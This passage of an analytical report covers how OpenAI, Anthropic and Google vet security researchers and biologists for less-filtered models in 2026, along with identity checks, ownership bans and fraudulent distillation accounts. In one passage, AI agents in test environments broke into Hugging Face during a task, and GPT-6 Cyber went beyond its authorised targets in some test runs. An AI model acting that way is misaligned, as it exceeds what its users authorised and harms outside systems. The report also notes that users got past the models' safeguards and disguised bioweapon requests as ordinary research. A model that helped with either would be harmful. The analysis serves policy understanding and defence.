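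In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps people who study malware. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and also let American and British government evaluators test it. Anthropic had announced Glasswing a week earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider scheme with Anthropic's short list of participants.

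OpenAI argued for broad access on the grounds that attackers will not have to wait for its next model. Existing models already help people find flaws, and users can get more out of them by giving them more computing time. OpenAI also expected many capable models, some with open weights, to become widely available soon. On this view, the risk depends on who is using a model and how well the company can monitor them. OpenAI wanted to judge this by objective evidence, such as identity checks, and to automate the judgement over time. It did not think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In June it added that defensive capabilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few".

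This argument is most convincing for small defenders, whom a company would probably overlook if it picked names by hand. It is less convincing for the most permissive models, because an automated identity check does not reveal a user's purpose. OpenAI in effect conceded this by limiting those models to a smaller group and reviewing applicants case by case. By June, its help page listed an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors it considered. That factor requires judgement and favours large security companies.

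OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differed in May. One request was for an exploit of a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions, but it wrote the exploit for a user with Trusted Access. A second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and tried the attack on a local test copy. The request included the website's name but no evidence that its owner had agreed, so at that level OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the user.

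In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, by then part of a larger security programme called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to the specially trained Cyber models, for writing exploits and testing systems by attacking them.

### The GPT-6 models

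Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, after tests found critical hacking abilities. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it blocked exploit writing for everyone and said that trusted Daybreak users would get more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

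GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, which many servers run on. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown and that the total was more than five times what a July study achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol.

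At first, only a select group of Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks and to set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. By default, requests from customers' own programs must come from approved networks, so someone who steals a customer's access key cannot use it from an unapproved network. For defensive work, OpenAI was offering early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

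Vetting users does not help if the model attacks something they never asked it to attack. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by giving it a hard assignment surrounded by other services that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, the model went beyond the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations. A rate of 0.07% would mean about 70 violations in 100,000 runs, though they may be rarer in ordinary work because OpenAI designed the test to make them tempting.

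Google runs a third scheme, the Fairwind Program, through which vetted defenders can use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Shao. When Google launched Argon in September, it gave vetted defenders access first.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, alongside Claude Opus 4.7. The programme relaxed the filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos remained available only through Glasswing. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", so most people who do specialised security work now have to apply to use Claude for it.

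All three tiers include Mythos but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. An individual with a paid subscription can therefore now apply for Mythos, which about 50 organisations had in April, but would face stricter filters than a power company's own attack team.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
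| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus evidence of a genuine testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access still blocks |
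| Security controls | A second login factor; access keys replaced at least weekly | Login that resists phishing, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A penetration test is an attempted break-in that the system's owner has authorised. The security controls matter because a criminal who cannot pass the check may try to steal an account from someone who has passed it. However, applicants only attest that the controls are in place. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access, its lowest tier, and will no longer allow long-lived keys there.

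The simple model shows why a developer might want several tiers. Suppose a light check admits 90% of honest applicants and 30% of malicious ones, while a strict check admits 50% and 2%. The light check is better only when the harm ratio is below about 1.4. Helping someone investigate a break-in probably has a much lower harm ratio than helping someone attack a bank's payment system, so a single check for both would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.

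Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government, so a European grid operator seeking access would presumably have to accept vetting by a foreign government. The arrangement resembles the list of approved organisations that Commerce Secretary Lutnick drew up in June, except that companies now apply for a place. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reported that existing Glasswing members would move into the Specialized tier.

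### Evidence that stands in for purpose

Anthropic cannot know what an applicant will do with the model, so it asks for credentials that honest security workers are more likely than criminals to have. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name for Red Team Access. It can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), authority to assign numbers in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE.

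Some of these items are stronger evidence than others. An accreditation means that another organisation has examined the firm, and the firm could lose it by misusing Claude. Credit for finding a flaw shows that the firm has reported at least one so that someone could fix it. A criminal group could earn a credit by reporting one minor flaw and keeping the rest secret, which has probably become easier now that AI models find thousands of flaws. Anthropic also accepts professional certificates from in-house teams, but these demonstrate skills that an attacker needs too.

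An in-house testing team must also show that its employer takes security seriously, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. The team then confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the closest the application comes to checking purpose, since permission separates a penetration test from a crime. But the team gives this confirmation when it applies, before most of its tests have been planned, so Anthropic has to trust that each later target is also approved.

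Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or on the issuer's website. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Refused applicants can try again after seven days, which helps an honest firm that applied from the wrong account. Reapplying also lets a fraudster learn which documents fail, but business and identity verification should help Anthropic recognise repeat applicants.

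### How the product sets the unit of access

Approved companies on an Enterprise plan can assign access to the capability by role. Those using the API can assign it by workspace, but must use a separate workspace instead of their default one. Companies on a Team plan cannot divide access among their users, which is presumably why Team plans are eligible only for Defense Access.

The seat limits are a problem for large companies that use the API, because every administrator of the company's account counts towards the limit, whether or not that person does security work. A company with 30 administrators would exceed the 25 seats of Specialized Access before adding any testers. Anthropic presumably counts administrators because they could grant themselves access. The rule gives companies a reason to have fewer administrators. A company could also apply from a separate account with fewer administrators,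 since each account needs its own approval anyway.

In June, OpenAI granted Trusted Access to an organisation's account or workspace reserved for internal security work. It told customers not to enable Trusted Access on an account that also powered products for outside users, and offered to help them set up a separate one.

A developer cannot see who is using a product built on its model, a problem that also arose with the export order. Both companies have rules to address it. Anthropic's rebuilt programme sets different rules for different types of product. In a managed service, a security firm's own staff use Claude, check the results and give the client a finished report. In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Firms can apply to offer either, though constrained products are limited to defensive work. Anthropic does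 not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves, because anyone who opened an account with the firm could then get the firm's level of access.

Customers of some other platforms that run on Claude can take part by applying to Anthropic directly, through a link the platform gives them. This is slower than letting the platform vouch for everyone, but Anthropic knows whom it has approved.

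OpenAI has gone further in letting other companies use its models in their products. In June it still forbade customers to resell or embed Trusted Access. By November it was inviting security companies, through *Daybreak*, to build GPT Cyber models into their own products, and had named Accenture, IBM and KPMG among its partners. Working through partners reaches many more organisations than direct applications would, but OpenAI then relies partly on those partners to know who their clients are.

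### Data retention

Many business customers ask an AI company not to keep their requests or the model's answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic normally requires participants in the Cyber Verification Program to give this up, because a record of requests is the main way to detect misuse, such as a verified tester starting to attack hospitals.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in April. It warned that it might limit "no-visibility uses" of its permissive models, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about the user and the purpose. According to its June help page, Trusted Access did not include zero retention by default.

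This condition excludes customers for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Banks, hospitals and law firms presumably want zero retention because they hold confidential records. Security teams have a further reason, since their conversations with the model describe weaknesses they have not fixed yet. Anyone who stole the 30 days of Mythos conversations that Anthropic keeps would have a list of ways into the customer's systems.

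Anthropic has gradually made exceptions to its retention requirement. The first application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero retention. By July, Anthropic was telling such API customers to open a separate workspace with retention turned on. Since October, an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. This system would have to stop a malicious customer from deleting the evidence.

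Companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's cloud services, can join only with a retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet let people review conversations that automated checks have flagged. A bank that would pass every other check can therefore be left out because of the cloud service it uses.

### A bug hunter, a testing firm and a hospital

An independent bug hunter, who finds flaws in companies' products and reports them for a reward, can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access from a paid subscription. The applicant must pass an identity check and describe the work, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Work for rewards programmes counts as internal use, so it needs no second approval, but subscribers on the cheapest eligible plan must pay for Mythos separately.

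Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real but not exploit development, and the two are hard to separate when a company pays only for flaws shown to be exploitable. An individual cannot apply for a higher tier, but could register a company, get credit for a flaw in its name and apply for Red Team Access as a testing firm. The credit would exempt the firm from having to be a year old and employ two certified testers. Anthropic says that having the right documents does not guarantee approval, and it might well refuse a one-person company with no history, but the written rules still give registration a surprising amount of weight.

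OpenAI gives individual bug hunters more access than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) opened both tiers to approved individuals, who have had to log in with a hardware security key since September. Individual researchers admitted to Daybreak Red can use the models that write exploits, and should get GPT-6 Cyber once it reaches all Red customers.

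To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a testing firm with five employees and no accreditation must first move to Enterprise or the API if it is on a Team plan. It then needs either a flaw credited to the firm or the required year of registration, certified testers and proof of recent work. It must also run background checks on its staff and control their devices, which is routine for a bank's supplier but may be new to a firm this small. Decisions currently take longer than two weeks, and the firm can have Defense Access while it waits if it qualifies.

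Approval covers only the firm's own systems. The firm earns nearly all its income by attacking clients' systems, so it has to apply again to offer a managed service, which takes about another week. OpenAI's June rules were simpler. Users could test systems they did not own if they had explicit permission and the client did not use the model. Specialist firms have been admitted to the older version of Anthropic's scheme. Escape, whose whole business is offensive security software, announced that it had been admitted for its research.

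A hospital's security team has the easiest application. It qualifies for Defense Access as an operator of critical infrastructure, has no limit on users and should hear back within two days. If it hires outsiders to test its network, the testing firm applies instead. Data retention may be harder to arrange, because logs from a break-in can contain patients' details that the hospital may have promised not to let other companies store. A hospital that expects to need Mythos has to apply before an attack begins.

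Many hospitals lack the staff or money to use a security model, and OpenAI has done more about this problem than about vetting. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* set aside $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and technical help. Operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and local governments can ask for support over six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* described a pilot that combines access with guided training for public bodies and water systems in more than 40 states.

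### Approvals, waits and refusals

The Next Web reported in September that thousands of defenders in about 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak. That is ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had after its June expansion, but only 1% of those that need such tools if the total is 200,000. Calculating a pass rate for honest applicants would require knowing how many OpenAI refused and how many gave up.

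Waiting times seem to vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon under the older programme. Red Team applicants now wait in a queue, and customers who get Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more working days after approval.

Honest users also run into the filters before they apply for access. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude in April to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Claude refused on the grounds that the request appeared to break the rules. In August Axios reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from the leading models. These accounts show that the models refuse some ordinary security work, but not how much.

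Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may still block work their tier allows. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told one member to check first that the right account had approval, and then to report the block as a possible mistake. Anthropic added that it would keep blocking work such as developing ransomware, whatever the user's status.

Part of the reason is technical. A company can turn off a separate filter for one account, but a model also learns during training to refuse certain requests, and it refuses them for every user. OpenAI measured the effect on requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users, who had the filters removed. Blue users are not supposed to need such help, so the refusals did them little harm. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for people vetted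 to do this work, completed only 57.3%. To raise that rate, OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a program that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the login cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester may need that program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts. Once the model stops refusing such requests, the main protections left are OpenAI's vetting of users and its monitoring of what they do next.

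## Biology: from blocking nearly everyone to vetting researchers

Security professionals could apply to Anthropic for looser filters two months before Fable 5 came out, but biologists had no comparable programme. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it diverted almost every biology request to an older model, no matter who sent it. Anthropic narrowed the filter in early August, and by the end of the month it had admitted the first vetted researchers to Mythos for professional biology.

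### The launch filter

A year earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had introduced much narrower biology safeguards with Claude Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying it wanted to target only "the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic did not try to block help with every weapon that might kill people but could not cause a pandemic. It also vetted some customers by hand and exempted them from the filters.

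Fable 5 was far more capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that the company's tests showed it could give malicious users abilities they "could not find anywhere else". Anthropic did not yet have a filter that could reliably pick out the dangerous part of biology, so it blocked nearly all of biology. It said the alternative was to delay the general release by "weeks or months" while it improved the filter.

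Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to wait. It had already said customers would get Mythos-level models within weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026), and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models.

The company promoted the new models partly for their skill in the life sciences, as HLTH (2026) reported two days after the launch. But customers who asked the public version for help with drug discovery got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting.

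### The safety margin

Anthropic divides biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. Its filter blocks the first two and part of the third, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Without this margin, the filter would let through some dangerous requests that looked slightly more innocent than they were.

Suppose that a filter scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous) and blocks everything that reaches a cut-off. It receives 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off widens the margin, with results like these (the numbers are illustrative):

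| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 1 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops 15 more harmful requests and causes 9,000 more false alarms, or 600 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 20 stops only four more and causes another 50,000 false alarms, or 12,500 for each harmful request stopped. A wide margin therefore makes sense only if missing a harmful request is thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

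With a fallback, a false alarm can do little harm, because the user still gets an answer. If an answer from Opus is worth 20 cents less than one from Fable, the last step in the table costs $2,500 for each harmful request it stops. That is worth paying if one in a million such requests would lead to a $10 billion disaster, because each would then do $10,000 of expected harm. A student asking how cells divide may not notice the difference between the models, but a chemist partway through a long design task could lose much more than 20 cents.

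### Why the same request can serve a vaccine or a weapon

In some subjects, a developer can block the most dangerous step and allow the rest. Anthropic did this in cybersecurity in September, when it let the public model Fable 5.1 find software flaws but not write exploits for them. Partly as a result, its cybersecurity filters interrupted users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session.

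Biology often has no such dividing step. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked work on isolating toxins would have blocked that research, but allowing such work would also help some poisoners.

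A single request also contains little information about the project behind it. In its May 2025 report on the new safeguards, Anthropic assumed that someone building a weapon would need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months. Each query could pass for ordinary research, and a filter has to classify it within moments.

A filter that misses a dangerous biology request may also contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

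### The August revision

Anthropic announced a new filter on 7 August. The company had rewritten the filter's "constitution", the rules for what to block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

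In Anthropic's tests, the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. A similar cut would reduce the 60,000 false alarms in the example to 9,000. Raising the old filter's cut-off to just above 50 would have the same effect, but the filter would then miss about five harmful requests instead of one. A retrained filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can avoid some or all of those extra misses. Anthropic says it both narrowed the margin and improved the filter's ability to distinguish them. It did not report how many harmful requests the revised filter misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from each change.

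The 85% figure is also a poor measure of what changed for working biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described it as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. People trying to understand a blood test or pass an exam benefited most, and doctors got more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

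When the filter blocks a virologist, it has correctly recognised dual-use work, so Anthropic does not count the block as a false alarm. Better training therefore cannot solve this problem. To help the virologist without helping everyone else who sends the same request, Anthropic had to find out who was asking.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic built its user check for biologists with the US government. It announced on 27 August, in *Expanding support for scientists*, that the first participants had enrolled. In September, access was still limited to a set of US organisations, and R&D World described the scheme as invitation-only. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic.

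The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters designed for professional research and development. It leaves the other safeguards, such as those on cybersecurity, in place. The inclusion of Opus and Sonnet suggests that the filters on Anthropic's weaker models also hinder some legitimate biology.

There are reportedly two kinds of approval. Standard-use approval covers a team and comes up for renewal every year. High-risk approval covers one project, comes up for renewal every six months, and removes the life-science blocks. If so, approvals become narrower as the risk grows. A team that designs antibodies could work for a year without reapplying, while a group that studies how a virus spreads would have to justify that specific project. The NIH also approves access to genetic data by project, and its system has the same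 weakness, which is that the stated purpose may be false.

Monitoring can partly make up for this, but Anthropic's 2025 scenario involved a weapons project that might last for months. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos conversations for 30 days, so they would cover only part of such a project unless the company noticed something early and kept the relevant conversations longer.

Drug companies may find even 30 days too long, because their conversations can describe compounds they have not yet patented. Anthropic has made exceptions for some security customers but has announced none for life scientists, who will have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under that system, the customer holds the records and, by default, its own staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets but makes the employer responsible for noticing if one of its scientists is doing something dangerous.

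### OpenAI's routes for life scientists

OpenAI began with a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, which it had trained for biology and drug discovery. It launched the model on 16 April 2026 and offered it only to vetted business customers in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and run the model in a secure system that only approved staff could use. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

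OpenAI now has several overlapping routes for life scientists.

| Route | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | Fuller answers on dual-use topics, but no help with weapons |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
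| Rosalind Discovery | Mainly organisations with a business contract | An older Rosalind model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after further review | More capable Rosalind models for frontier research |

OpenAI monitors users in Discovery, the lower of the two Rosalind tiers, more strictly than users in Research. Research applicants undergo more vetting, so OpenAI seems to treat vetting and monitoring as partial substitutes. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of Research organisations.

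According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approving one laboratory does not give access to everyone with an email address at the same university, and an administrator can turn the model on for individual approved users. Customers may use the model only for internal work and may not build it into products for outsiders. An academic laboratory in the United States can apply through its lead scientist without a large contract. OpenAI lists no equivalent for laboratories elsewhere, so they presumably need a business agreement. Like the older schemes for pathogens and genetic data, this system works best for scientists at established institutions.

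OpenAI also makes institutions partly responsible for misuse. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone responsible for insider threats and to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. If the organisation's users break the terms and a third party suffers damage, the organisation must generally cover OpenAI's costs. This gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff. But no university could pay for a pandemic, so the promise offers little protection against the most serious harm.

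OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree about the level of danger. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* rates the model's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's next risk tier, after tests that included an exercise pairing biologists with AI experts. Anthropic still kept the restrictions it had put on Mythos 5.

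The main difference is timing. OpenAI had a user check for Rosalind at launch, whereas Anthropic enrolled its first biologists about 11 weeks after releasing Fable 5. But broad filters are also a problem on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

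### Complaints, and calls for tighter control

The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, objected that Fable 5's launch filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a user's past interest in biology might get all their requests blocked. He was more worried about the precedent. He argued that if every future model had to have the same guardrails, laboratory science would lose a major source of faster progress for decades, and governments might then regulate existing biotechnology harshly.

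The August revision addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework but did nothing for laboratory science. The strength of that part of the objection depends on how many researchers the verification programmes admit and how quickly. An undergraduate who wants to learn virology, or a scientist between jobs, is unlikely to qualify for a programme for professionals.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists from several countries have called for stricter limits on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. A model trained without such data might need less filtering, but the developer could not give a vetted vaccine researcher the missing knowledge by relaxing a filter.

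Verification programmes are a compromise between these positions. The biosecurity specialists Carter and Butchello (2026) addressed how to run them in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Their framework covers the wider range of biological AI tools. Many of these come from academic laboratories that have no staff to vet users, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can pay people to read applications.

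### Research lost and misuse prevented

Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the blocks prevented, but Anthropic's experiments give an idea of what biologists were missing. The company asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs against 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%. At 12.5%, a laboratory has to make and test about eight designs for each one that works, compared with two at 50%.

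Most biologists could not use Mythos for this, and Fable would not do it. *Claude accelerates protein design*, an August report by Anthropic on earlier results, acknowledged that the company's most capable model was still blocking life science research tasks. That month, Anthropic also began offering scientists a heavily discounted subscription, but biologists and chemists who took it could use only Opus models for their research.

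They may have lost less than these results suggest, because Opus was improving too. By August, the fallback for biology had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 with its filters on and 29.0% for the cheaper Opus 5. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the scores suggest that many scientists would have gained little by paying for Fable 5. On a later protein-design test run without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%.

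That last comparison also weakens the case for restricting Mythos in particular. If Opus 5.5 is nearly as good at designing proteins, an attacker who gets around its filters gains nearly as much as one with access to Mythos. One test of protein design does not show that the two models would be equally helpful in making a weapon, but it does mean Anthropic's protection depends heavily on the filters of its cheaper models.

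Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* provides some evidence of attempted misuse. It describes cases, reported by Anthropic in September, in which researchers hid their locations and the purpose of their work. Some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

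These cases support Anthropic's claim that people with dangerous aims disguise them as ordinary research. They also illustrate the problem of intermediaries, since Anthropic could not cut off the whole platform without also refusing its honest scientists. They do not show how much harm the broad launch filter prevented. Estimating that would require knowing which requests the older, narrower safeguards would have allowed, and whether the researchers could have got the same help from another model.

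### Whether Anthropic should have waited

Anthropic announced the better filter 59 days after launching Fable 5. The US export order kept the model offline for about 18 of those days, so customers had it for about six weeks before the change. If Anthropic had held the launch until the better filter was ready, programmers, lawyers and others outside biology would have lost those six weeks of use. Biologists would have gained nothing, because in the meantime they would have had only the Opus models that the original filter was already sending them to.

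The case for waiting therefore rests on the risk that the launch filter would fail. If the broader June filter was as hard to trick as the narrower August one, it should have let less through, so anyone who thinks the August filter was safe enough for a general release should probably think the same of the June filter. But the June filter may have been easier to trick. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of the launch, and two more months of testing might have exposed a similar weakness in biology.

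Whether it was worthwhile to release Fable 5 early depends heavily on how much biological harm the launch filter let through. Suppose that early access was worth $50 million a week to people outside biology, and that the filter let through 1% of the harm an unfiltered model would have caused. Early release was then worthwhile if the unfiltered harm would have been less than $5 billion a week, which is the expected cost of a one-in-a-thousand weekly chance of a $5 trillion pandemic. If the filter let through 10%, the limit would fall to $500 million a week. Nobody knows the real figures, but a filter that blocks nearly a whole subject is much more likely to keep the share near 1% than one that tries to separate harmless virology from dangerous virology.

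On this evidence, releasing Fable 5 with a coarse filter was better than delaying it, though adding a working user check would have been better still. Anthropic had been exempting customers by hand since May 2025, so it knew more than a year before the launch that some biologists would need exemptions. OpenAI had shown in April that a developer could vet at least a few large drug companies before releasing a biology model to them.

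Anthropic might reply that it could not safely give researchers a much stronger model until it had agreed terms with the government, which had barred foreigners from using the model three days after its launch. That may excuse some of the 11 weeks before the first biologists enrolled. It is a weaker excuse for the months before June, when Anthropic was already vetting organisations for Glasswing and could have started asking a few vaccine laboratories the same questions.

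## Identity checks and country bans at AI companies

Most people who use an AI model never apply to a vetting programme for security staff or biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic screen them with simpler checks: a list of permitted countries, a rule about who owns a business customer and, for some features, a photographed identity document and a selfie. The vetting programmes also depend on these checks, because a credential is of little use unless it belongs to the applicant.

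### From location to ownership

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its programming interface, and warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses the service or offers access to it elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves China, but The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* points out that people there can still get access through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from.

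A Chinese company that wanted Claude could also, more simply, sign up through a subsidiary in a country that Anthropic served. Anthropic said that companies were doing this, and the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began to refuse any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation is based. The rule also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud platform. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first public move by a major US AI company to refuse customers because of foreign ownership.

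Anthropic was worried about who could give orders to a customer's staff. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that such companies might use Claude to build military tools or train rival models. A company can fairly easily open an office in Singapore while its headquarters remain under its home government, so ownership is a better indicator of the risk than location.

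Majority ownership is still a coarse trait. Anthropic's threshold resembles the 50% rule in sanctions law, but that rule concerns owners on a government blacklist, while Anthropic's covers every majority owner from an unsupported region. A game studio in Singapore loses access to Claude if its parent company is in Shanghai, even if neither has ever worked for an army. A firm with a 45% Chinese shareholder keeps access, even if that shareholder controls the firm in practice. The rule does not depend on employees' nationality, so a Chinese engineer at an American bank was unaffected until the US order of June 2026.

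Ownership is also harder to check than location. An internet address indicates where a request comes from, but nothing in the request shows who owns the customer, so Anthropic has to ask or search company records. The Decoder puts the revenue lost to the rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that Anthropic takes the risk seriously. But Anthropic also gains if its rivals cannot study its model, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive had already argued publicly for technological sanctions on China.

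### Fraudulent and resold accounts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to each company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, information from others in the industry. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral investigation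 would be.

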